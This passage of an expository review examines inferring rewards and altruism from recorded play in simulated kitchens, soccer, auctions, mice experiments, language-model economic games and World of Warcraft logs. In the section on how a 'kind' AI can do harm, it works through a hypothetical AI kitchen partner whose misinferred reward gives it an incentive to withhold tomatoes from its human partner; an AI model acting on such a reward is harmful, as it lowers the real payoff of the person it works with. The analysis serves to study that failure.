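This is the softmax equation for the reward with every state's value set to zero, so it fits the recorded play perfectly. But it only restates the old behaviour as a reward, and nothing in it depends on the partner. A player trained on $\hat{r}$ will repeat the chef's old habits with everyone, including passing onions to someone who has no use for them.

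A more demanding test measures how much true reward a player loses by pursuing the inferred reward under new conditions $P$:

$$L(\hat{r}, P) = V_P^{*}(r) - V_P^{\hat{\pi}_P}(r).$$

Here $r$ is the true reward, $V_P^{*}(r)$ is the most a player could earn under it, and $\hat{\pi}_P$ is the best policy for the inferred reward. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this measure for a single player, with $P$ as the environment's dynamics. In a game, $P$ would also include the partners' policies.

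Fu and colleagues propose a different criterion, which compares the highest totals a player could reach under the inferred reward and under the true one, for each possible set of opponents. This comparison can miss serious mistakes. For example, if a chef gains 1 by stepping left and the inferred reward instead gives 1 for stepping right, the two highest totals are equal.

*Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (2024) shows a related difficulty in imitating a coordinator who recommends actions to a group, as a navigation app recommends routes. If everyone follows the recommendations, the learned coordinator only has to achieve the same results as the original. But even if it matches them perfectly, some members can have an arbitrarily large incentive to deviate, because deviations lead to situations for which the recordings contain no recommendations.

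### Simulated soccer

Researchers ran tests of this kind as early as 2014, using a soccer game with two players and 20 squares. A player scores by carrying the ball into the goal or by shooting, and a shot's chance of success depends on the shooter's square. When both players land on the same square, the ball changes hands with a fixed probability. The game is zero-sum, and the observer knows both policies exactly.

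*Comparison of Multi-agent and Single-agent Inverse Learning on a Simulated Soccer Example* (Lin, Beling and Cogill, 2014) inferred the rewards in two ways. The multi-agent method assumed that the two players were in equilibrium, while the single-agent method treated the opponent as part of the environment. A player using the multi-agent rewards then played 5,000 rounds against one using the single-agent rewards. Each computed an equilibrium policy as if its own rewards were the true ones. When the probability of losing the ball stayed at its original value of 0.6, the multi-agent side won between 63% and 100% of the decided games, depending on the prior assumptions. It also won at least 62% when that probability changed to 0 or 1.

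One likely reason is that the single-agent reward averages over the opponent's recorded actions. It can show that a player is worse off when the opponent has the ball near the goal, but not that the player loses the point because the opponent shoots. Without that information, a player cannot work out a good defence.

Lin, Beling and Cogill's *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Zero-sum Games* (2014) tests inferred rewards against an opponent who knows the true ones, because beating a worse method does not show that a reward is close to the truth. A newcomer learns the rewards by watching two players and then plays against one of them. The table shows the newcomer's share of decided games over 10,000 rounds for three new probabilities of losing the ball. The shot error is the typical error in the inferred chance of scoring from each square.

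| What the newcomer used | Shot error | Wins at 0.4 | Wins at 1 | Wins at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0 | 50.0% | 50.1% | 49.4% |
| Good guess about goals, with structure | 0.026 | 49.2% | 49.8% | 49.8% |
| Poor guess about goals, with structure | 0.067 | 49.6% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| Good guess about goals, no structure | 0.206 | 37.6% | 37.3% | 49.3% |
| Poor guess about goals, no structure | 0.454 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
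| Random moves | – | 22.8% | 19.2% | 22.9% |

"Structure" means assuming in advance that a shot's success depends only on the shooter's position and that all other moves in a given state earn the same reward. With these assumptions, even a poor initial guess led to rewards that were good enough for a tie.

The newcomer won no more often when the shot error fell from 0.067 to 0.026, but at 0.454 it did worse than a player moving at random. The poor guess had assigned 0.8 points to every state where a player held the ball. A newcomer who still believed this would have little reason to shoot, which may be why it never won.

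Testing under only one new rule could also have been misleading. The newcomer with a good guess about the goals but no structure nearly tied when players could not take the ball from each other, but lost more than 60% of games otherwise. When nobody can take the ball, a player can carry it to the goal, so mistakes about shooting hardly matter.

### Auctions with weaker rivals

Fu and colleagues ran a test with new opponents in a first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays what they bid. Their program observed four simulated bidders who valued the item at 1.0, 1.33, 1.66 and 2.0 on average. The researchers then lowered the average valuations of the first bidder's three rivals by 1 and replaced the first bidder with a new player that used what the program had learned.

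The program represented the first bidder's reward with either a neural network, which could learn almost any payoff function, or a restricted model, which was given the auction's payment rule and learned only the bidder's average valuation. The table shows what the new player earned under the true payoffs.

| Method | Original rivals | Weaker rivals |
|---|---|---|
| True valuation | 0.257 | 0.464 |
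| Inferred valuation | 0.252 | 0.458 |
| Neural-network reward | 0.223 | 0.366 |
| Copied bidding strategy | 0.208 | 0.386 |

With the inferred valuation, the player earned about 99% of what it could have earned with the true one. With the neural-network reward, its earnings fell from 87% of the best result to 79% when the rivals changed, and it did no better than by copying. Fu and colleagues suggest that the neural-network reward fitted the original auction but didn't capture how the game works away from that equilibrium, just as their program missed the penalty for crashing in the game of chicken.

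Copying was already well below the best result with the original rivals, at 81%, and reached 83% with the weaker ones. The table is therefore poor evidence that copying fails *because* the rivals change. A copied strategy should in principle cause problems, since a bidder facing weaker rivals can usually win with a lower bid. (Fu and colleagues say that the player should bid higher, which is the wrong way round for an ordinary first-price auction.)

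The restricted reward worked because an auction's rules determine nearly everything about the payoffs except the valuations. It would be less reliable for a bidder who also enjoyed making a rival overpay, since a single valuation cannot represent that motive. Fu and colleagues mention watching the same player against varied opponents as another remedy, but they did not test it.

### Learning from varied settings

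Villin and colleagues tried the one-player version of this remedy. They generated random environments with 20 states and five actions, and gave each method 100 demonstrations by a simulated expert, either from one environment or from a set of ten. They then tested each method in 1,000 new environments. The table shows each method's worst-case loss of true reward, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Ten evenly varied environments | Ten unevenly varied environments |
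|---|---|---|
| Reward learned from one of the ten | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour copied from one of the ten | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Reward learned from all ten in rotation | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned from chosen environments | 2.86 | 12.63 |

A reward learned from a single environment did worse than copying. Rotating through evenly varied environments greatly reduced the loss, but rotation helped much less when several of the ten environments were nearly alike. In that case, choosing each new environment by how much it could still reveal about the reward worked better. The program mostly chose environments that were typical of the set, plus the one that differed most from the rest.

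Villin and colleagues also prove a two-part bound on the loss. The first part shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows. The second comes from aspects of the reward that none of the available environments can reveal, so more recordings from those environments do not reduce it. New conditions can also lead players into states that they rarely visited before. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, address this by pooling recordings of agents with different rewards, so that one agent's recordings can cover states that another rarely visited.

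### Three chefs and an AI partner

Villin and Dimitrakakis varied the partners instead of the environments. In their kitchen, two chefs at a time make tomato soup. They can pass ingredients across a table, but they can block each other's path. The kitchen had 3,420 states and was the largest that fitted in their graphics processor's memory.

Chef 1 gets a reward of 1 for delivering a soup, chef 3 gets 1 for cooking, and chef 2 gets 1 for either. All three are slightly antisocial, with altruism levels drawn evenly from −0.25 to 0. Each inference method received 1,000 recordings, which either all showed chefs 1 and 2 together or were divided among the three possible pairs.

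Villin and Dimitrakakis then replaced chef 1 or chef 2 with an AI partner. When it took chef 1's place, it pursued

$$\hat{r}_1(s,a_1) + \lambda_{\text{AI}}\,\hat{r}_2(s,a_2),$$

where $\hat{r}_1$ and $\hat{r}_2$ are the inferred intrinsic rewards. They varied $\lambda_{\text{AI}}$ from −8 to 8, although the recordings contained no altruistic behaviour at all. The remaining chef selfishly pursued its true intrinsic reward. For each level, they compared what this chef achieved with what it would have achieved beside an AI that knew the true rewards (the oracle). The table gives average errors over five runs, scaled as before so that random guessing scores 1.

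| Method | Intrinsic reward error | Difference from the oracle's policy | Error in the chef's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| PORP with PSG, three pairs | 0.016 | 0.082 | 0.025 |
| PORP with PSG, one pair | 0.225 | 0.340 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL, one pair | 0.330 | 0.254 | 0.450 |
| Copied behaviour | – | 0.188 | 0.548 |

With recordings of all three pairs, PORP produced an AI partner whose effect on the chef closely followed the oracle's at every altruism level. Most of this success came from the variety among the pairs. With only one pair, PORP's error in the chef's value was 13 times as high, and its lead over MAMQL was less than twice the standard error of the difference. Copying was certain to do badly here because a copied policy has no altruism setting to adjust. The copied policy was closer to the oracle's than MAMQL's was, but it had a worse effect on the chef's results.

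The comparison with the oracle is also more informative than the reward error. Most moves in a kitchen earn nothing. If one in a hundred earned a reward, a program that predicted zero for every move would have an error of about 0.03 for intrinsic rewards, not far from PORP's 0.016. But an AI partner built on those predictions would have no reason to help at any altruism level.

### How a "kind" AI can do harm

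When Villin and Dimitrakakis raised the altruism level of the kitchen AI built from MAMQL's rewards, its partner did no better and sometimes did worse. They attribute this to MAMQL not fully separating altruism from intrinsic reward. MAMQL had nearly matched the experts in Haynam and colleagues' driving test, but the trained players in that test only had to play with one another.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A chef works with a selfish colleague who, for reasons of their own, puts a tomato on the empty table half of the time. The table holds one tomato and stays empty for at least a step after the chef takes it. Each tomato the chef takes is worth 0.5 to the chef, because it leads to a soup. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an observer could instead infer a reward that also includes these false terms:

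- a gain of 0.45 for every step when the table is empty
- a loss of 1 for taking a tomato
- a loss of 0.1 for each step of leaving a tomato on the table.

With this colleague, the extra terms do not affect the chef's choices. An empty table adds 0.45 to the reward now, but half of the time a tomato follows one step later and brings a penalty of 1. The expected discounted penalty is $0.9 \times 0.5 \times 1 = 0.45$, which cancels the gain. Once the tomato is there, the extra terms subtract the same total whether the chef takes it now or leaves it for later.

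An AI that replaces the colleague can change how often tomatoes appear, so the terms no longer cancel. If the AI never puts a tomato on the table, the chef's inferred reward is 0.45 at every step, or 4.5 in total. If it always refills the table, the inferred total is zero. The chef's true total is zero in the first case and about 2.4 in the second. The more weight the designer gives to the chef's inferred reward, the stronger the AI's incentive to withhold tomatoes.

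Recordings with another colleague could reveal the mistake. If that colleague put tomatoes on the table nine times out of ten, the false reward would make the chef less eager to take them than the true reward would.

### What the kitchen test leaves out

The designer chooses $\lambda_{\text{AI}}$, so the AI partner does not use the inferred altruism levels and the test checks only the intrinsic rewards. PORP's altruism error was 0.008, but the chefs' levels were all close to zero. If random guessing means a uniform draw from −5 to 5, a program that always answered 0 would have a lower error, 0.0025. The experiment is therefore not evidence that PORP can tell a mildly hostile chef from a selfish one.

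All the chefs were simulated, including the AI's partner, which stopped being antisocial for the test. A real antisocial person might keep blocking the pot, or take weeks to notice that a new partner was helping. The kitchen and recipe did not change, so the results do not show how well the rewards would work in a different kitchen.

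## Laboratory experiments with people, animals and language models

Experimenters don't set the preferences of the people and mice they study, so they have no true reward to compare with the inferred one. The same is true of a language model, whose training shapes its choices without anyone specifying a reward for the game. Researchers can only check the inferred reward indirectly, by testing whether it predicts choices that were not used to infer it, whether the same player yields the same reward on another day or in another game, and whether the reward agrees with a separate measure of the same trait.

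An inferred reward can pass all of these checks and still be wrong. A chef who passes onions to a partner because they believe the rules require it will do so again next month and in any other kitchen with the same rules. Each time, an observer will wrongly infer that the chef cares about the partner.

### A kitchen that favours one chef

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, inferred rewards from how 300 US adults played a cooking game. Of these adults, 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Two chefs work in separate halves of a kitchen, and each scores 10 points for every onion soup they deliver in a 60-second round. Each soup takes three onions. The left chef has onions close to the stove, while the right chef has to walk further for them. The left chef can put an onion on a counter between the two halves, which saves the right chef the walk but takes up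 the left chef's own time.

The other chef was a program. When it worked on the right, it called for help each time it passed the counter empty-handed. Participants did not know that they were playing with a program, according to a University of Washington statement. Since the program followed fixed rules, the researchers could safely treat it as part of the kitchen and use a one-player inference method. However, every participant had the same partner in Round 1, and it takes a change of partner to distinguish concern for the partner from a liking for passing onions.

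In that first round, with participants on the left, White participants shared an average of 0.14 onions per delivered soup (standard deviation 0.21) and Latino participants shared 0.24 (standard deviation 0.28). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (P < 0.001), but the groups overlap widely. Judging by the reported test statistic, group membership accounts for about 4% of the variation in sharing. In both groups the standard deviation is larger than the average, which suggests that many people shared little or nothing and a few shared a lot.

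The unit of these averages is doubtful. Participants delivered 2,958 onions in Round 1, 476 of them (16%) to the shared counter. The remaining 2,482 would make about 830 soups, which implies 0.57 shared onions per soup, far above either group's average. The averages look more like the proportion of onions that participants gave away.

The groups also differed in gender, with women making up 78% of the White group and 52% of the Latino group. Men shared more than women, and in Oliveira and colleagues' analysis this effect was twice the size of the cultural one. The cultural difference remained when they controlled for gender, age and politics, but they trained the reward functions on each group's play without these controls. The "White" and "Latino" rewards may therefore partly reflect gender.

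In Round 2 participants moved to the harder side, where the program gave onions to half of them and none to the rest. When they returned to the easy side in Round 3, those who had received a minute of help shared about twice as much as before, which changed the behaviour from which their rewards were inferred. The others' sharing did not change.

### From recorded moves to a reward

Oliveira and colleagues cut the Round 1 recordings into short traces, each starting when a participant picks up an onion and ending when the participant puts it on the counter or in their own pot. They trained one reward function on each group's traces. For comparison, they trained a third on only the traces that ended at the counter and a fourth on only those that ended at the pot.

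Each reward function is a small neural network that takes 18 numbers describing the current state. Six give the chef's position relative to the onion store, the counter and the stove. Four give the direction the chef faces, and four mark progress along the shortest path to the stove with an onion. The last four record whether an onion is on the counter, whether onions are in the pot, and whether each chef is holding an onion.

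Training alternates between finding a policy for the current reward and correcting the reward. The correction for each state $s$ is

$$\mu_{D}(s) - \mathbb{E}[\mu_{r}(s)],$$

where $\mu_D(s)$ is how often the participants visit the state and $\mathbb{E}[\mu_r(s)]$ is how often the program expects to visit it under the current reward. If participants put an onion on the counter in 16% of traces and the program does so in 5%, states with an onion on the counter become more rewarding.

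Onions in the pot had a high value in the rewards inferred for both groups. An onion on the counter and the other chef holding an onion were both worth more in the Latino group's reward than in the White group's. On a scale where onions in one's own pot are worth 1, the other chef holding an onion was worth 0.27 in the Latino group's reward and 0.08 in the White group's.

These values depend on which features the researchers chose, and the researchers adjusted the list after seeing training results. The 18 numbers don't include the other chef's score, the call for help or any help received earlier. A participant who wanted the other chef to do well and one who merely responded to a flashing exclamation mark would both appear to value the other chef having an onion. Because the reward doesn't take past help into account, it also cannot represent the change in Round 3.

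Training one reward per group also hides individual differences. If one person in four gives away every onion and the rest give none, the group's traces look much like those of a group where everyone gives away a quarter. The inferred reward then describes a moderately generous chef, which may not match anyone in the group.

### New kitchens and donated money

Oliveira and colleagues next applied the rewards to six new kitchen layouts without further training. They compared the groups by a sharing ratio,

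$$\text{SR} = \frac{\text{average reward per step on the way to the counter}}{\text{average reward per step on the way to the pot}},$$

with rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The ratio was higher for the Latino reward than for the White one in every layout.

However, the ratio depends on distance as well as preferences. For example, a chef might gain 1 for delivering an onion to either the counter or the pot, and nothing along the way. If the counter is three steps away and the pot is five, the average rewards per step are 1/3 and 1/5, and the ratio is 1.67, although the chef values both outcomes equally. Both groups' ratios were relatively high in the layouts where helping took fewer steps than cooking. Potential shaping, which leaves behaviour unchanged, can also alter the ratio by moving reward between steps.

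The last test replaced onions with money. An AI agent started with 5 units and another agent with 2. Each lost 1 unit per step, or 2 units one time in five. Every six, eight or ten steps, the AI received 5, 10 or 15 units and the other agent received 2. At each step the AI could keep its money or donate 1 unit. The researchers manually matched "onions in pot" with "I have the resource" and "other agent has onion" with "other agent has the resource". The AI therefore received a reward of 1 for every step on which it had money, plus 0.27 or 0.08 for every step on which the other agent did, and a penalty of 1 whenever its balance reached zero.

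These numbers give a rough threshold for donating. One unit supplies a partner that has run out for about one step. Being short of that unit later would leave the AI about 2 worse off, from a lost reward of 1 and a penalty of 1. Donating is worthwhile if the AI's chance of being short later is below half the weight on the partner, or about 13% for the "Latino" agent and 4% for the "White" one. The "Latino" agent did donate more often, and both gave more when they had plenty and the other agent had run out.

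This outcome was nearly certain from the start. Raising the weight on the partner can never make an agent that optimises its reward keep the partner solvent for less time on average. The donation test confirms that the program can carry a weight from one task to another, but not that the people whose behaviour the weight was inferred from would do the same, because no participant played the donation game or any of the new layouts. Oliveira and colleagues propose testing people on the donation game, and say that a mismatch would mean the AI was culturally misaligned.

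### What inference added to counting onions

A count of shared onions already ranks the Latino group above the White group, and the sharing ratio and donations give the same ranking. Oliveira and colleagues accept that a program trained to mimic each group would also reproduce its average behaviour. They argue for inferring rewards because a reward built from features can apply wherever those features recur, while a copied policy covers only the original situation. They add that people can inspect the value of a feature such as "other agent has onion" more easily than the inner workings of a large network.

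The first argument is right in principle, and experiments with simulated players have supported it when the method had enough variety to learn from. It is still a prediction for the cooking experiment, which did not compare the inferred rewards with a copying program on new human play. The inspection argument is stronger for the four yes-or-no features than for the network as a whole, because the network can make the value of one feature depend on all the others.

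The stakes were also low, because participants received a fixed payment ($2 on the main recruitment platform) however many soups they delivered. An onion was therefore worth a few seconds and some points to them. Oliveira and colleagues suspect this may have widened the gap between the groups.

### Concern for others in simple choices

Economists usually pay participants according to their choices and use much simpler games. Charness and Rabin (2002) asked people to choose between two ways of splitting money with someone who had no say. Manning and Horton, who later gave the same choices to language models, describe six versions with different payoffs. Because the recipient cannot respond, an observer does not need to know what the chooser expects anyone else to do to infer the chooser's preferences.

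A standard model of such choices comes from Fehr and Schmidt (1999). Person $i$, who receives $x_i$ while the other person receives $x_j$, values the outcome at

$$U_i = x_i - \alpha_i \max(x_j - x_i,\, 0) - \beta_i \max(x_i - x_j,\, 0).$$

Inequity aversion has two parameters, as it does for Mohamed and colleagues' simulated players. Here $\alpha_i$ is the dislike of being behind and $\beta_i$ is the dislike of being ahead (not the rationality parameter). Suppose someone can either keep 8 and give 2, or choose 6 each. The first option is worth $8 - 6\beta_i$ and the second 6, so choosing the equal split implies that $\beta_i$ is at least 1/3. Further choices with different payoffs narrow the range, and a softmax allows for occasional inconsistent answers.

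The model can be translated into altruism levels. When person $i$ is ahead, the formula becomes $(1-\beta_i)x_i + \beta_i x_j$, which ranks outcomes the same way as an altruism level of $\lambda = \beta_i/(1-\beta_i)$. When person $i$ is behind, $\lambda = -\alpha_i/(1+\alpha_i)$. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) gives typical human estimates of 0.2 to 0.3 for $\beta_i$ and 0.6 to 1.0 for $\alpha_i$. A typical person would have an altruism level between 0.25 and 0.43 when ahead and between −0.38 and −0.5 when behind, so no single $\lambda$ describes both cases. The participants in the cooking game could share only while they had the easier kitchen, so their rewards cannot show how they would treat a partner who was better off.

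#### Stability across people, games and time

Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2016), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, sorted people into types estimated from the data and found three. One type is strongly altruistic and another moderately so. People of the third type are selfish, except that they put a large negative weight on the payoffs of people who are ahead of them. The method assigned individuals to types with little ambiguity, and the assignments were stable over time. Knowing a person's type also substantially improved predictions of their behaviour in additional games.

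Separate parameters for each individual added little or nothing to those predictions, so much of the difference between two people of the same type may be noise, or may matter only in the game that produced it. The result also suggests inferring one reward for each type of player, with types based on behaviour rather than demographics, as a middle course between one reward per ethnic group and one per person.

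Predictions in a new game also depend on the assumed shape of the utility function. If every extra euro is worth the same, the Fehr–Schmidt model predicts that a person dividing a sum freely will give nothing when $\beta_i$ is below 0.5, as with a typical value of 0.25, and exactly half when it is above. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) avoids this by assuming that each extra euro is worth less as people get more money. It estimates preferences individually for 96 people, finds substantial differences between them, and uses the estimates to predict their behaviour in other games. The sample excludes people whose estimates fell outside set limits, including some whom the model describes worst.

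People's choices also depend on how a game is presented. Oliveira and colleagues cite an experiment in which Maasai men played a trust game differently when the experimenter framed it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. A reward inferred under one framing may therefore fail to predict choices under the other, even if it predicted every choice under the first.

### Mice that lead and mice that follow

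Mice cannot answer questionnaires, and experimenters cannot easily offer them a choice between two divisions of a reward. Zhang and colleagues applied MA-UITD, their method for fixed recordings, to the movements of five pairs of mice. Each pair received a reward only if both mice went to the same zone of an arena. During training, such pairs settled into stable roles, with one mouse leading and the other following.

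A mouse's reward could depend on almost anything, so Zhang and colleagues limited it in advance to a sum of three terms, one each for the mouse's own position, its partner's position and the distance between them. In the pair they show in detail, the leader's reward depended mainly on its own position. Across the pairs, followers valued being close to their partner more than leaders did (P = 0.026, in a paired test at a single short distance).

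With five pairs, a test that uses only the direction of each difference gives a P value of 0.0625 even if the follower's value is higher in all five. The reported P value of 0.026 therefore also relies on the differences being similar in size and roughly normally distributed, which five pairs are too few to establish. This P value is also for only one point on the distance curve, and it would overstate the evidence if the researchers had picked that point after seeing the curves.

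The meaning of the result is less certain than its direction. A mouse counts as a follower because it goes where its partner goes, so saying that it values closeness nearly repeats the definition. A follower might also care only about the experimenter's reward and stay close because it expects the leader to choose the zone. These explanations are harder to separate because the inferred reward is a sum of separate terms, which cannot exactly represent what the mice gain when both are in the right zone at once. Some of the value of the experimenter's reward may therefore appear as a value for closeness.

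Pairing a follower with a new partner that wanders at random would be a better test. A mouse that likes company should stay close to the new partner, while one that uses its partner as a guide should learn to stop following. Zhang and colleagues present the mouse results as a description that could inform studies of the brain.

### Preference estimates for language models

Researchers can repeat an experiment on language models thousands of times with small changes. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, gave ten open-weight models a sum to divide with another party that could not refuse. Most offered close to an even split. The Fehr–Schmidt parameters that fit these choices imply a stronger aversion to inequality than researchers typically find in people. The models' reasoning also referred to known results in economics, so some of the fairness may come from recognising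 the experiment.

*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* fits the same formula to language models' play in the ultimatum game, where the responder can refuse an offer. The lowest share $s$ that a responder accepts gives an estimate of its dislike of being behind, $\alpha = s/(1-2s)$. The typical human values of $\alpha$ correspond to a minimum of 27% to 33% of the pot. Offers were whole numbers, from pots of 10 or less. With a pot of 10, raising the lowest accepted offer from 2 to 3 moves $\alpha$ from 0.33 to 0.75, so a small change in behaviour can greatly change the estimated preference.

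Offers in the ultimatum game are a poor guide to altruism because a selfish proposer may also offer more for fear of rejection. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How does AI Distribute the pie?*, conclude that language models' most generous offers reflect the risk of rejection. Comparing offers with those in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse, separates the two motives, since only the fear of rejection disappears. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, made that comparison with ten models. Only five offered more when the recipient could refuse, so fear of rejection is a good explanation for only some models' generosity.

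#### From choice tests to games

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, compared preferences inferred from simple choices with those inferred from games. They tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in three games of up to five rounds: contributing to a public good, paying to reduce the risk of a shared loss, and drawing on a resource that can run out. The prompt stated the exact rule the model's partner would follow, which largely removes the problem of inferring what the model expected its partner to do.

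The value of an outcome is

$$U = \frac{m(1-\theta_a)\,X + m\,\theta_a\,Y + vE - q\,|X-Y|}{10},$$

where $X$ is the model's own earnings, $Y$ the partner's and $E$ an environmental outcome, and $m$, $v$ and $q$ are the weights on money, the environment and inequality. Altruism is $\theta_a$, the share of the weight on money that goes to the partner's earnings, and it corresponds to an altruism level of $\lambda = \theta_a/(1-\theta_a)$. Suppose a token contributed to the public good returns 0.6 to the giver and 0.8 to the partner. Leaving inequality and the environment aside, giving it is worthwhile if $\theta_a$ is above 1/3. The method estimates these preferences together with five kinds of imperfect choice, including short-sighted planning, a tendency to repeat the last action and random lapses.

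Without instructions about what to value, all three models had a $\theta_a$ of about 0.5 (an altruism level of about 1) in 15 choice tests, but close to 0 in all three games. The environment also mattered less in the games than in the choice tests. Bad planning cannot explain the gap, because it remained in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan. The partner may have contributed to the gap, since a prompt that spells out the partner's fixed rule might make the partner seem more like a program and less like someone whose earnings matter.

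Abels and colleagues then gave the models 24 written sets of priorities. For the 23 with a numerical target, the estimates correlated with the targets at 0.87 to 0.92 in the games and 0.83 in the choice tests. Correlations this high are easier to reach when many targets are extreme. Models told to care about their own earnings but not their partner's had an average $\theta_a$ of 0.05 in the games, and those told the opposite had 0.93. Intermediate instructions were harder to tell apart. Target weights on money of 1/3 and 1/2 produced average estimates of 0.47 and 0.48. An instruction to care only about the environment led to a weight of 0.99 in the shared-loss game and 0.42 in the resource game.

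As with other personas, the written targets are not true rewards, so predicting choices is a better test than matching the targets. Inferred preferences predicted unseen choices better than the targets did, even after Abels and colleagues refitted the parameters for imperfect choice around those targets. Parameters inferred from one game also predicted choices in another, usually at least as accurately as assuming that the model played perfectly according to its instructions. But Abels and colleagues transferred the preferences together with the parameters for imperfect choice, so it is unclear how much of this success came from the preferences.

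### How far wording moves the estimates

That study used one description of each game and one wording for each set of priorities. Other researchers have varied the wording and found that it can matter as much as the choice of model.

Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, measured social value orientation with a standard task of six choices, each between nine divisions of points. The task gives an angle, which is below about 22° for self-interested people and above it for cooperative people. They tested eight models with reasoning switched off. Each model was asked either to choose as a participant or to predict a participant's choice, with the options listed in the usual or the reverse order. All the average angles lay roughly between 8° and 37°, both common values among people. Most models' angles changed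 only a little when they were asked to predict instead of choose, but GPT-5.4 changed from self-interested to cooperative when the options were in the usual order. Reversing the order lowered the angle on average but raised it for GPT-5.4.

Cook and colleagues found that hiding the social setting, for instance by presenting the division as a currency exchange, led models to keep more. Switching from the first to the third person also changed their choices systematically. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) reports that models judged fewer divisions favourably when asked whether a division was "fair" rather than "acceptable", though the wording affected advanced reasoning models less. People are similarly sensitive to these words.

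| Change | Effect on the models | Does the underlying choice stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Options in reverse order | Lower orientation on average, higher for GPT-5.4 | Yes |
| First person to third person | Systematic shifts in the split | Nearly |
| "Acceptable" to "fair" | Fewer favourable judgements | No, the words differ in meaning |
| Choosing to predicting a participant | Usually small shifts, large for GPT-5.4 | No |
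| Division to currency exchange | More for the model itself | No, the other person disappears |

Only some of these shifts are evidence against a stable preference. A player who cares about others has no reason to give money away in a currency exchange, and a selfish player can correctly predict that someone else will be generous. Reversing a list doesn't change anything a player could have a preference about, so the shifts it causes are measurement errors. One remedy is to average over many neutral rewordings, an approach that *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) develops for the game in which one player alone divides the money.

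Saponara and colleagues also checked whether the measured orientation explained behaviour in a longer game. Two players alternate for up to six turns, and on each turn a player either stops the game and takes 75% of a growing pot or passes the pot on. Among the 326 people who played, those with a more prosocial orientation cooperated more. Across the eight models, orientation had no detectable relation to play. When a model was told a particular person's choices in the orientation task, its play changed in the expected direction and, on average, moved closer to human play. But in the version where both players get nothing if nobody stops, a program that tossed a coin at every turn still matched human play better than all but two of the models.

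A model could match human play closely without understanding the game. GPT-5.4 Mini came closest to human play in the version that ends in an equal split, although it passed the comprehension test for human participants less than a quarter of the time. Inferring its preferences from those moves would mean assuming that it knew what the moves did.

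## Records from live games, roads and markets

People in a laboratory cooking game play for a few minutes with little at stake. In one set of World of Warcraft records, half of the characters average more than three hours online on the days they are played, and some histories span years. Drivers and advertisers also leave long records, and their mistakes have more serious consequences than losing a few points.

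Records from live games, roads and markets don't include the players' true rewards. Researchers can't choose which players interact, and they rarely have a simulator or the game's transition probabilities, which most inference methods need.

### Why people play World of Warcraft

World of Warcraft is an online role-playing game in which players build up characters, called avatars, by fighting monsters and completing quests, alone or with others. For *World of Warcraft Avatar History Dataset*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2011) kept an avatar logged in on a Taiwanese server from January 2006 to January 2009. Every ten minutes, a program queried the server for the online avatars of the same faction. The records give the level, race, class, guild (a lasting club of players) and location, among 229 zones, of 91,065 avatars. About 13% of the snapshots are missing, and the rest don't show what the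 players were doing in a zone or with whom.

Wang, Sun and Zheng (2018), in *Beyond Winning and Losing*, used these records to infer what players want from the game. They say the records cover over 70,000 players. In their model, an action is either moving to another zone or staying. For the rewards, they chose five of the ten motivations in a theory based on surveys of 30,000 online players, selecting ones that can be observed in the records.

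| Motivation | What earns the reward | Inferred weight |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement | Gaining levels quickly compared with the average | 0.40 |
| Competition | Visiting battlegrounds and arenas, where players fight each other | 0.10 |
| Relationship | Time spent in the current guild | 0.21 |
| Teamwork | Recent visits to dungeons, raids, battlegrounds, arenas and enemy zones | 0.16 |
| Escapism | Long sessions and many days of play in a row | 0.12 |

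None of these rewards depends on how well other players do. A high weight on relationship means that a player acts as if staying in a guild were worth something, which could be because they like its members or because the members help them.

### Inferring weights from logs alone

Wang and colleagues assume that players maximise a weighted sum of the five rewards, with weights $\phi$. For each motivation $i$, a neural network estimates $Q^i(s,a)$, the total discounted reward a player would collect by making move $a$ in state $s$ and then pursuing only that motivation. The network learns from logged steps, each with a state, a move and the next state. The steps can come from any player in any order, so the method doesn't need a simulator or transition probabilities.

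A linear program then looks for weights that make the recorded moves look as good as possible:

$$\min_{\phi,\,\xi}\; \sum_{(s,a)} \xi_{s,a} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \phi \cdot \big[Q(s,a) - Q(s,a')\big] \ge -\xi_{s,a} \;\text{ for every alternative } a'.$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ lists the five estimates, and $\xi_{s,a} \ge 0$ is the amount by which the recorded move falls short of the best alternative. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, which is meant to exclude a reward of zero everywhere. But an avatar at the maximum level cannot gain another level, so putting full weight on advancement still gives it a reward of zero everywhere and a perfect fit.

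Adding up the separate estimates also overstates the value of keeping options open. Suppose a player gives advancement and teamwork a weight of 0.5 each. From one zone, the player could earn 10 of either but not both, while another zone offers 7 of each. The best weighted total is 5 from the first zone and 7 from the second. The program values the first at $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 10 = 10$, so a sensible move to the second looks like a mistake. Wang and colleagues retrain the network on the combined reward before they predict moves, but by then the estimated preference weights already contain the error.

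### What the weights mean

Wang and colleagues read the weights as percentages, with advancement making up 40% of the average player's motivation. But the five rewards are measured in different units, including visits to arenas and time in a guild. If the relationship weight of 0.21 applies to guild time in days, measuring that time in weeks would raise the weight to 0.65 and lower the advancement weight to 0.18, even though the player's preferences were the same.

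Comparing groups is safer, as long as the units stay the same. Players below level 50 put more weight on advancement than those at level 50 or above. Warriors put more weight on advancement, and priests, whose spells heal and strengthen teammates, put more on relationship. Guild members put more weight on relationship and teamwork than players without a guild.

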